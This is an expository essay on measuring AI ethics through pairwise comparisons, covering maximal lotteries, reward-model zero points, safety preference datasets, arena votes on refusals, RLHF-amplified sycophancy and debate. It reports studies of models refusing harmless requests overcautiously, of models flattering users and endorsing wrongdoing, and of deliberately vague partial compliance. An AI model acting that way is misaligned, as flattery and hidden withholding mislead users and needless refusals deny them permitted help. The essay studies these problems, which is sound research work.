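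When no model beats all the others, evaluators can report a mixture instead of a winner. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability *p*ᵢ, chosen so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If *M*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s wins against model *j* minus its losses, as a share of their comparisons, the condition for every opponent *j* is

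Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*M*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

For the 90% cycle, the lottery gives each answer a one-third probability. Suppose instead that the cycle is uneven, with B beating A 90% of the time, C beating B 70% and A beating C 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins, so B comes first, C second and A last. B leads mainly because it beats A so heavily. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets 57%, A 29% and B 14%.

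*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this decades-old idea to AI leaderboards. On Arena's votes about general quality, the standard lottery put all the probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse with users of some languages. The researchers therefore propose a "robust lottery", which maximises its win rate in the group where it does worst. The robust lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

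A lottery is a reasonable way to report that several models share the top place, but a less attractive way to choose moral advice, because two users with the same problem could get opposite recommendations by chance.

### Must "morally better than" be transitive?

A cycle in people's verdicts doesn't prove that the answers' moral worth runs in a circle. Philosophers disagree about whether that is even possible.

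Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that circular preferences can be correct. Their best-known argument starts with a period of terrible torture. A much longer period of very slightly milder torture seems worse. Repeating this step many times leads to an immensely long life with a mild ache. Each step seems to make things worse, but most people would choose the ache over the torture. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin suggests that the factors relevant to a comparison can depend on what is being compared. Duration may matter most when comparing neighbouring cases, and intensity when comparing the first case with the last. If that is right, an answer may have no fixed degree of goodness for an absolute score to measure.

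John Broome replies in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that transitivity is part of what a comparative means. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann must be taller than Carol, and "better than" works the same way. Broome also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, so he would rather reject a step in the series than transitivity.

Michael Huemer gives a different argument against cycles in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, and that none affects the value of the others. If we start with all three and replace A with B, B with C and C with A, each replacement is for the worse, so the new combination should be worse than the old one. But it contains the same three things. A defender of cycles can answer that the value of a combination is not always the sum of separate comparisons between its parts,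 which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

The singer example does not settle the dispute. Someone who accepts transitivity can say that counting criteria is a poor guide to which answer is better, because it ignores the size of each advantage. B's false praise could lead the user to lose a livelihood, and that harm may outweigh B's advantages over A in kindness and autonomy. The torture argument is harder to dismiss this way because it doesn't rely on counting criteria.

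### Why scores cannot cycle

Absolute scores avoid cycles because numbers have an order. If B scores higher than A and C scores higher than B, then C scores higher than A. This holds only if each answer keeps the same score throughout. A noisy judge who rescored the answers for each comparison could still produce a cycle.

As with the car advertisement, the total depends on how much each criterion counts. In the next table, each answer in the singer example gets 3 points for every first place, 2 for every second and 1 for every third.

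| Criterion with double weight | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | Three-way tie |
| Honesty | 9 | 7 | 8 | A, C, B |
| Kindness | 8 | 9 | 7 | B, A, C |
| Autonomy | 7 | 8 | 9 | C, B, A |

Every weighting removes the cycle, but doubling each criterion in turn puts a different answer first. Choosing a weighting is a moral decision about, for example, how far kindness can make up for dishonesty, and the judge's rankings cannot settle it. Using majority rule is also a moral decision, because it counts every criterion equally and ignores how far ahead an answer is. A rubric at least states its weights, so other people can dispute them. Its author could also report the three scores separately, without a total, but a developer who needs one answer would still have to decide which criterion matters most.

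## Can a model win by being only the less bad of two?

Even when comparisons produce a clear winner and no cycles, the winner may be unacceptable. This matters most when developers train models on the verdicts, because the training data often record only which answer won.

### The missing zero point

Researchers who train reward models usually write Bradley-Terry strengths as logarithms. The reward for answer *i* is *r*ᵢ = ln *s*ᵢ, and the formula becomes

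P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)).

As with Elo ratings, the expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are 3 and 1, the better answer should win 88% of the time, and the same is true if they are −1 and −3. We therefore cannot tell from the votes which rewards belong to good answers.

Suppose 88 of 100 raters prefer B, the "sold as seen" advertisement, to A, which hides the faulty brakes, and 88 of 100 prefer D, the honest advertisement, to C, the curt refusal. The votes are the same, although both answers in the first pair are dishonest and both in the second are acceptable. Further comparisons could show that raters prefer D to B, but not which answers are acceptable. Raters could rank the four answers the same way whether they found all of them acceptable, none of them, or only the higher-ranked ones.

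Rewards are even harder to compare across prompts. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the rewards would fit their votes equally well if every reward for one prompt rose by 5 and every reward for another fell by 5. A reward of 2 for an advertisement therefore need not mean the same as a reward of 2 for medical advice. In practice, a reward model generalizes across prompts, which probably limits such shifts, but the comparisons do not rule them out.

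### From "less harmful" to training data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a related problem at Anthropic. Researchers asked crowd workers to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two. Models trained on this data learned what to avoid, but learned little about what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. Early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

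The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. Choosing the best would help only when at least one answer was good.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model instead of crowd workers to compare answers for harmlessness. The researchers gave the model a conversation, one of 16 principles and two possible answers, with no third option. One principle began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" In the basic version, the researchers turned the model's probabilities for the two answers into a label such as 90% to 10%. The two figures always added up to 100%, whether or not either answer was acceptable.

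This does not mean that most of the 182,831 winners were bad. Both answers in each pair came from a model that the researchers had already trained on revised answers, and the first revision had almost always removed most of the harmful content. The labels did not record how good the winners were, which depended on the model that wrote the answers.

In other datasets, the standard for a preferred answer can be very low. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the answers in two widely used collections of safety comparisons. It classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. In the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that they examined, it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. The researchers say these answers were rejected for being less helpful, not less safe.

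They go too far in describing the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, because a label that prefers B is correct if B is less harmful than A. The mistake is to treat B as an example of a safe answer. The percentages also rest on one AI judge's reading of one safety policy, so a different judge or policy could give quite different figures.

The effect of a bad winner also depends on how developers train the model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training tends to increase

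log [π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)] − log [π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)],

where *w* is the winner, *l* is the loser, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a reference model gives to it. Again only a difference matters. If B beats A, training makes B more likely relative to A, but it does not necessarily make B more common. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, discuss a known side effect in which both answers become less likely, especially when they are hard to tell apart. The model must then give other answers more often, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any better.

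### Do pairs of good answers train better?

If only the difference in quality between two answers matters, a model should learn as much from two excellent answers as from two poor ones with the same gap. Two studies of general answer quality tested whether the absolute level matters too, and their results seem to conflict.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had an AI model score answers from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of answer pairs that differed in overall quality. They kept the distribution of score gaps the same across sets, so a pair scored 9 and 7 in one set could correspond to a pair scored 3 and 1 in another. Pang and colleagues instead chose pairs in which both answers had the same score.

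| | He and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap within pairs | Same distribution in every set | Zero |
| What differed between sets | Winner scored 8 or more, 7, or 6 or less | Both answers good, or both poor |
| Pairs per set | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Effect of using good pairs instead of poor ones | 9.35 points better across benchmarks | 1.2 points worse on LLaMA-3-8B, 0.5 points better on Mistral-7B |

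The figures for Pang and colleagues are differences in win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, but only the Mistral result fits this conclusion. Both differences are also about the same size as the uncertainty in the win rates, since the paper reports standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points for models with similar scores.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider the gap between the scores in each pair. When two answers have the same score, the choice of winner is close to arbitrary, so the model can learn little from the pair, however good the answers are. Both sets left LLaMA-3-8B with a lower win rate than the 10.2% it had before this training. The pairs in the study by He and colleagues contained real differences, and there the quality of the answers seems to have mattered a great deal.

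Their 9.35-point difference is probably larger than the gain a developer would see, because it comes from comparing the best pairs with the worst. When He and colleagues added the requirement for high scores to a mixed dataset they had already improved in other ways, the average benchmark score rose from 42.6 to 44.0. Poor pairs may also differ from good ones in ways other than quality, such as coming from harder prompts.

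Neither experiment shows how training on less-bad winners affects a model's ethics. A low-scoring answer may be honest, and the benchmarks mostly tested abilities such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. Researchers could test the question more directly by training one copy of a model on pairs like A and B and another on pairs like C and D, with raters equally decisive about both kinds of pair. They would then count how often each copy hides a danger from someone.

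### Letting raters reject both answers

The simplest remedy is to let raters reject both answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserve this option for pairs in which both answers deserve 2 or less out of 5 for helpfulness, so a winning answer should deserve at least a 3. The researchers removed unsafe prompts and answers, so the dataset covers general quality.

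Three to five people judged each pair, and a single vote for "neither" removed it. This cautious rule can discard many good pairs. If each rater chose "neither" by mistake on 5% of pairs, independently of the others, three raters would wrongly remove 14% of pairs and five would remove 23%. One strict rater, like the first scholar in the study of Islamic ethics, could remove far more. Removing the pairs also loses a record of the prompts on which both models failed.

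Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the rejections and use them to set the zero point. They treat rejecting every answer as an "outside option" with a reward of exactly 0. The chance that a rater chooses answer *i* is then

P(*i*) = e^*R*ᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ e^*R*ⱼ),

where *R*ᵢ is the answer's reward and the sum runs over all the answers shown. The 1 stands for the outside option, since e⁰ = 1. With this option, the two pairs of rewards that both gave an 88% win rate predict very different votes.

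| Rewards | Choose the better answer | Choose the worse answer | Reject both | Better answer's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 88% |
| −1 and −3 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 88% |

An answer's reward can also be calculated from the votes, as the natural logarithm of the number of raters who choose it divided by the number who reject both answers. If 259 of 1,000 raters choose B, 35 choose A and the rest reject both, B easily beats A, but its reward is still negative, at ln(259/706), or about −1.

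A positive reward means that a rater who saw only that answer would be more likely to accept than reject it, but it does not show that the answer is ethical. An answer that 55% of people accept has a reward of 0.2, even if the other 45% think it is seriously wrong. If all the raters were dishonest sellers, A could have a positive reward. The standard can also vary by prompt, as Rho and Lee intend, because people tolerate small errors in a creative text that they would not tolerate in a factual answer.

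The formula has a weakness when raters see many answers. It predicts that 73% of raters will reject a single answer with a reward of −1, but that only 21% will reject all the answers if there are ten with that reward. The drop makes sense if each extra answer gives raters another chance to find something acceptable, but not if all ten hide the faulty brakes. Rho and Lee accept that answers with related faults would need a more complicated formula.

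A zero point also exposes a risk in using a reward model for best-of-*N* selection, which is that each extra answer gives the reward model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose every answer to a prompt is bad, and the reward model mistakenly gives 5% of bad answers a positive reward. The system approves a bad answer 5% of the time if it writes one answer, 34% if it writes eight, and 81% if it writes 32.

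Rho and Lee found the same tendency in a simulation with film reviews. A small model wrote the reviews, a sentiment classifier counted the positive ones as acceptable, and random noise simulated the variation in human choices. As the number of reviews to choose from rose from 1 to 32, the chosen reviews improved on average, but the number of unacceptable reviews the system approved rose from 104 to 210 across 1,000 prompts.

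In the simulation, the system wrote 16 reviews, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise wrote 16 more. Raising the pass mark as the system wrote more reviews reduced the number of unacceptable reviews it approved from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. If nothing passes, such a system can decline to answer or refer the user to a person. The simulation supports the arithmetic, but it involved no human raters or moral judgments.

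### Safety labels beside the preferences

Labelling each answer as well as comparing it also fixes the zero point. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. A worker could therefore record that A is more helpful than C, that C is less harmful than A, and that only C is safe.

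The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a "cost model" on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model gives more harmful answers higher numbers, and the labels fix its zero. The researchers imagine a borderline answer with a cost of 0, and treat each label as the result of a comparison with it. An unsafe answer is more harmful than the borderline one and a safe answer is less harmful. The model's estimate of the chance that an answer with cost *C* is unsafe is

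1 / (1 + e^−*C*).

If A has a cost of 3 and B has a cost of 1, A is more harmful in 88% of comparisons, as before. But the costs are positive, so both are probably unsafe.

Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to give the most helpful answers it could while keeping the cost at or below zero. They found it too difficult to guarantee this for every answer, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. The training algorithm increases the penalty for harm when the average is too high and reduces it when the average is low enough. Without a margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 could offset one with a cost of 9, so a model can meet the limit and still give a dangerous answer if most of its other answers are very safe.

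After three rounds of this training, the share of answers that crowd workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test prompts. When people compared answers directly, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating the original model about 80% of the time. The Elo gain alone would not have shown whether the new model's answers were harmful 2% of the time or 40%.

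The comparisons were still useful. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used a safety classifier's output as the cost than when they used labels and comparisons together. Comparisons also reward making an unsafe answer less unsafe, which labels don't do because they put slightly unsafe and appalling answers in the same category.

Separating the questions may have helped the raters too. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. These are raw percentages, and the gains are modest.

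Other researchers use safety labels to correct the comparisons before training. *BSO* (2026) describes a method called SafeDPO, which reverses a preference if the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe. It leaves a pair of unsafe answers unchanged. A rule in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) picks the more helpful answer if both are harmless, and the less harmful one otherwise.

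### A pass mark before the comparison

A stricter approach is to keep a pair only if the winner is acceptable. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use two filters to prepare pairs for safety training. One removes pairs whose answers have similar risk scores. The other, which they call the "Acceptable Winner Filter", removes pairs whose winner has a risk score above a fixed limit. If answer A has a risk score of 0.9 and answer B has 0.6, B wins and the pair might pass the first filter, but the second would remove it if the limit were 0.3.

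The next table shows how these rules apply to the car advertisement, assuming that the original preference was for the answer the seller would find more useful, that A and B are unsafe, and that C and D are safe.

| Pair | Original winner | Reverse if only the loser is safe | Helpfulness only if both are safe | Remove unsafe winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | Pair removed |
| B and C | B | C | C | Pair removed |
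| C and D | D | D | D | D |

Only the last rule prevents an unsafe answer from winning in any of the three cases. It also removes the comparison between B and C, which could have taught the model that a refusal is better than a misleading advertisement. A developer could keep that lesson by reversing the preference before applying the pass mark.

Kumar and colleagues' filter goes further, keeping only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. That excludes C against D, the comparison that shows why an honest advertisement is better than a curt refusal. Kumar and colleagues report that models trained with their method almost never refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, although training only on the remaining pairs might seem likely to bring back Anthropic's early problem of models that avoid harm by refusing too much. This result does not show that the models had learned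 to respond well to harmful requests, because refusing harmless ones is only one way to be unhelpful.

An evaluation can also use a pass mark, as *PresenceBench* did by giving incorrect answers no credit for winning. In an ethical evaluation, raters could first pass or fail each answer and then compare only those that passed. A model would get no credit for B's win over A, and its failure against D would remain on record even though D won.

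### Is there a line between permissible and wrong?

Using a pass mark assumes that being acceptable differs from being better than something else. People make this distinction in ordinary moral judgments. Stealing £10 is better than stealing £100, but it is still wrong. Giving £100 to charity may be better than giving £10, but both are permissible. On this view, advertisement B can be better than advertisement A even if nobody should write B.

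When every option would cause some harm, a person who picks the least harmful one has done nothing wrong. But the two answers shown to a rater are rarely the only ones possible. The model could have written a different answer or refused, so showing that answer B is better than answer A does little to justify B.

Scalar consequentialists hold that actions are better or worse according to their consequences, and that there is no further fact about which ones are permissible. Alastair Norcross, who defends this view in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), gives the example of a duty to donate a tenth of one's income to charity. Going from 9% to 10% does about as much good as going from 8% to 9%, so it seems arbitrary that only the first increase should turn a wrong action into a right one.

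If Norcross's scalar view is correct, the zero point in a reward model is a pass mark that people chose rather than a moral boundary they discovered. Developers would still have good reasons to choose one, since they have to decide which answers to block and when to release a model. They would also need more than comparisons, because knowing that an answer is less harmful than A does not tell them how harmful it is.

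People who do believe in a line face a different problem. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagines that two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Yet if someone refuses to save both, it would be strange to advise them to save neither.

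The case raises two problems for a simple pass mark. First, saving one child would be heroic if nobody could save the other, and is wrong only because it is possible to save both. Whether an action is permissible can therefore depend on the alternatives. Second, a rule that rejects every wrong action before comparing the rest would reject saving one child but allow doing nothing, even though saving one child has the better outcome.

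Suppose a user wants to donate £5,000 to save lives, and an AI model recommends a charity that would save one life with it. A rater who sees only this answer may think it excellent. But if another answer names an equally reliable charity that would save two lives for the same money, the first recommendation looks much worse.

A rival answer is not always the right alternative to compare against, however. It may be worse than the first answer, or it may depend on information that the first model did not have. The morally relevant comparison is with what the model could have said, and the rival answer is only one sample of that. A rater judging a single answer could make the same comparison if the rubric included the question of whether a clearly better answer was available without greater drawbacks, and provided enough information to answer it.

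## Do arenas, RLHF and debate reward the more ethical answer?

A pass mark keeps bad answers out only if the people applying it judge ethics, and in arenas and RLHF they usually judge something else. Arena voters choose the answer that meets their own needs, so a car seller who wants a deceptive advertisement will sincerely vote for it. In RLHF, raters often say only which answer is "better", which they may take to mean more pleasant or agreeable. In debate, the judge is supposed to want the truth but usually can't check it.

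### How refusals fare in arena votes

Refusals help show what arena voters want, because an ethical refusal puts the model's rules ahead of the voter's request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes, each comparing two answers to the same prompt. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated ethical refusals, which cite concerns such as safety or legality, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information. It was about 88% accurate on a test set.

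In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same pairs to two AI judges. The table shows how often each kind of answer won, lost and tied.

| Answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% / 33% / 31% | 46% / 44% / 9% | 50% / 47% / 3% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

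Users disliked both ethical and technical refusals, but disliked ethical ones more. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. The AI judges instead treated technical refusals as worse.

Ethical refusals won 31% of GPT-4o's verdicts but only 8% of the users', and lost about half the time with both. GPT-4o declared ties for 19% of ethical refusals, compared with 41% for users. It also declared fewer ties for normal answers and technical refusals, but there the difference was split about equally between wins and losses. For ethical refusals, nearly all of it went to wins. These are totals, so they don't show which individual verdicts differed.

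Pasch suggests that AI judges favour ethical refusals because developers trained them to value caution, and does not say whether the users or the judges are right. The data fit that explanation, but the users, unlike the AI judges, had also written the prompts and wanted the answers. People reading a stranger's request for help with a fraud might also favour a refusal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need votes from people who did not write the prompts.

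A large penalty for each refusal may have little effect on a model's ranking, because refusals are rare. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers. With ties counted as half a win, a normal answer earned about 51.5% of the available points and an ethical refusal 28.5%. An otherwise average model that refused 2.7% of prompts would lose only about 4 Elo points, and one that refused 10% would lose about 16. The same voters would penalize a cautious model much more heavily in an arena full of sensitive requests, which are the most relevant to an ethics evaluation.

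Answers that voiced an ethical concern and then helped anyway won 27% of their comparisons with normal answers, a much higher share than refusals won. An answer that warns against hiding a car's faults but still provides the advertisement is therefore likely to get far more votes than a refusal, although the warning does not make the buyer any safer.

### What users do after a refusal

Voters lose nothing by voting against a refusal, so their votes may exaggerate how much people mind refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"), measured what users did after a refusal, using logs of ordinary conversations with 15 models. The data were restricted to opening prompts that a moderation tool gave at least a slight risk score.

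People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so comparing users who met a refusal with users who didn't would be misleading. Kireyev got around this by using the randomness in models' answers, since the same model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers an almost identical one in another. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent gangster's speech. One met a refusal and left, while the other got the speech and carried on. The main estimate also used conversations without such a close match, with a statistical adjustment for the prompt's content and riskiness.

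Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the raw gap from 21 points to 3, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. The drop shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version. These estimates assume that nothing outside the measured features of a prompt affected both the refusal and the user's next step. For six of the 13 combinations, an unmeasured factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal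 to overturn the result.

Whether a user keeps chatting is an even worse measure of ethics than a vote. A user might leave because a refusal was annoying, or because it persuaded them to drop a bad idea. Users who stay may still be pressing for what the model refused. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one case where refusals seemed to increase further messages, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

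### Refusals judged one at a time

If comparing answers caused people to dislike refusals, that dislike should disappear when they rate single answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated answers one at a time on seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each person read a user's request and the user's harmless or malicious motive, then rated the answer from that user's point of view. One request was for classic jokes, which the user wanted either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn into something offensive.

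The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing a user with a malicious motive, and flat refusals least. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a related topic did somewhat better than flat ones. "Partial compliance", a general answer without usable details, came second and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

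Comparing answers is therefore not the only reason raters dislike refusals. Participants also rated refusals poorly on a scale that asked how appropriately the model had handled ethical considerations. Those ratings depended mainly on whether the answer matched what the participant expected, and hardly at all on the motive. Asking directly about ethics did not help much when the rater was playing the person who wanted the answer.

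The finding is less alarming than it first appears, because the researchers had screened every answer to exclude harmful content and had worded the requests neutrally. Participants who preferred full compliance were choosing harmless jokes rather than instructions for a crime. They were also playing a role, and some may have forgotten their motive by the time they rated the answer.

Partial compliance raises an ethical problem because users may not realise that the model has held something back. The researchers define it as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model is refusing. A rubric that rewards honesty might score a flat refusal higher because the refusal is explicit, even though users rated it lower for that reason.

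The reward models' rankings differed from the participants' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, on the same kinds of answer. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, and several models ranked a flat refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. Two reward models ranked full compliance first on openly harmful requests, whatever the motive. Training with either of those two would push a model in nearly the opposite direction from training with one of the others.

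### Refusals that deserve to lose

Voters were sometimes right to prefer another answer to a refusal. In the car example, the honest advertisement D deserves to beat refusal C. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through a moderation tool, which did not flag 70% of them. Many of these concerned harmless matters such as jokes or cheating in video games. The tool misses some bad requests, since a request for an advertisement that omits a fault contains no violence or hate. But a model that won't help someone cheat in a video game is probably being overcautious.

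Voters penalized refusals somewhat less when the prompt was flagged. Refusals won 11% and lost 43% of comparisons on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on other prompts. Even on prompts about illegal activity, where refusing was most likely to be right, refusals lost more often than they won (34% to 15%).

The way a refusal is written also affects how it is judged. Among ethical refusals, each additional standard deviation of length went with about 9 points more wins. Longer refusals often include an explanation or an alternative, though length also helps ordinary answers. Short refusals can be insulting. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 answers, found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that blames the user. Someone who made an innocent request has good reason to rate such a refusal lower.

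All these figures leave out the most useful fact, which is whether the answers that beat ethical refusals were harmful. Pasch recorded whether the winning answer was also a refusal or carried a disclaimer, but a loss to A, the deceptive advertisement, counts the same as a loss to D. The votes rewarded better behaviour if most winners were like D, and worse behaviour if most were like A. Raters with no stake in the request could settle this by labelling a few hundred of the winning answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

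### How comparisons teach flattery

Voters' wishes do more damage in RLHF than in an arena, because developers train the model to satisfy them. The best-studied result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. It found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred, even after allowing for whether the answer was true.

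Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference of this kind can grow. Their analysis concerns factual beliefs, not ethics. Take a user who states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour one group over the other. If agreement wins such a comparison with probability *p*, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of

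ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

between the two rewards. A model trained on those rewards then gives answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) e^(*βr*(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability before this training, *r*(*y*) is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the same rater preference, the model agrees after training 39% of the time when *β* is 1, 76% when *β* is 5, and 96% when *β* is 10.

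With many possible answers, the result depends on the average log-odds over all the mixed pairs, so agreement can win most of the comparisons and still get the lower reward. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs. In nine of them, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant, only 5% do. The average log-odds are −0.11, which slightly favours correction, because the raters' strong rejection of flattery in one pair outweighs their mild preference for it in the other nine. This calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, and Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion can fail when it doesn't.

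To see how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the answers more truthful.

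The researchers also conjecture that a rater who wrote the prompt may hold the mistaken belief it expresses, and so prefer the answer that repeats it. If so, training data from people who judge answers to their own prompts should produce more flattery than data from independent raters. Nobody has yet tested this, but it would apply to arenas, where the voters write the prompts.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, the right penalty equals the reward gap, 0.41, and returns the model to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty prevents training from making flattery worse but doesn't remove the flattery that was there before. It also requires someone to identify which beliefs are false, which is feasible for a belief about the capital of Australia but much harder for a user's belief that a lie to a friend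 was justified.

### Models that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for moral flattery on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied the stories in *Scruples*. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of actions in a separate collection of harmful statements, including one about copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. These percentages exclude answers that took no clear position.

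The Reddit community's verdict does not prove that the writer was wrong, though the result was similar when the researchers used crowd workers' judgments instead. The Reddit users found fault with the writer even though they, like the model, had only the writer's side of the story.

The researchers then tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one reply, which either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to endorse their behaviour or to criticise it. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version in points on a seven-point scale.

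| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The last row matters most for evaluating ethics. Moral trust means belief in the adviser's integrity, which is close to a judgment of how ethical the adviser is, and participants rated the flattering version higher. They often called it "objective" or "fair". They were also about 13% more willing to return to it after the first and third experiments, so a developer who tracks repeat visits has a reason to keep the flattery.

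Each participant saw only one reply or spoke to only one model, so their judgments were absolute, yet they still rewarded flattery. This counts against *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which traces flattery to the question "which response is better?" According to that paper, a choice between two answers cannot capture a rater's full preferences, and agreement with the user is one of the crude signals that survive, so no amount of comparison data would solve the problem. Comparisons may well lose information, but a score from a flattered user has the same fault. Shapira and colleagues also found that reward models don't always favour agreement.

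Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people would recognise the flattery if they read both replies. A critical reply might mention the other person's feelings, which the flattering replies did less often, and so show readers what the flattering reply left out. It might equally make the flattering reply seem kinder by comparison. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so part of each effect may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

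### Two advocates or one

Debate is meant to address a different weakness in the judge, ignorance. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two copies of a model answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

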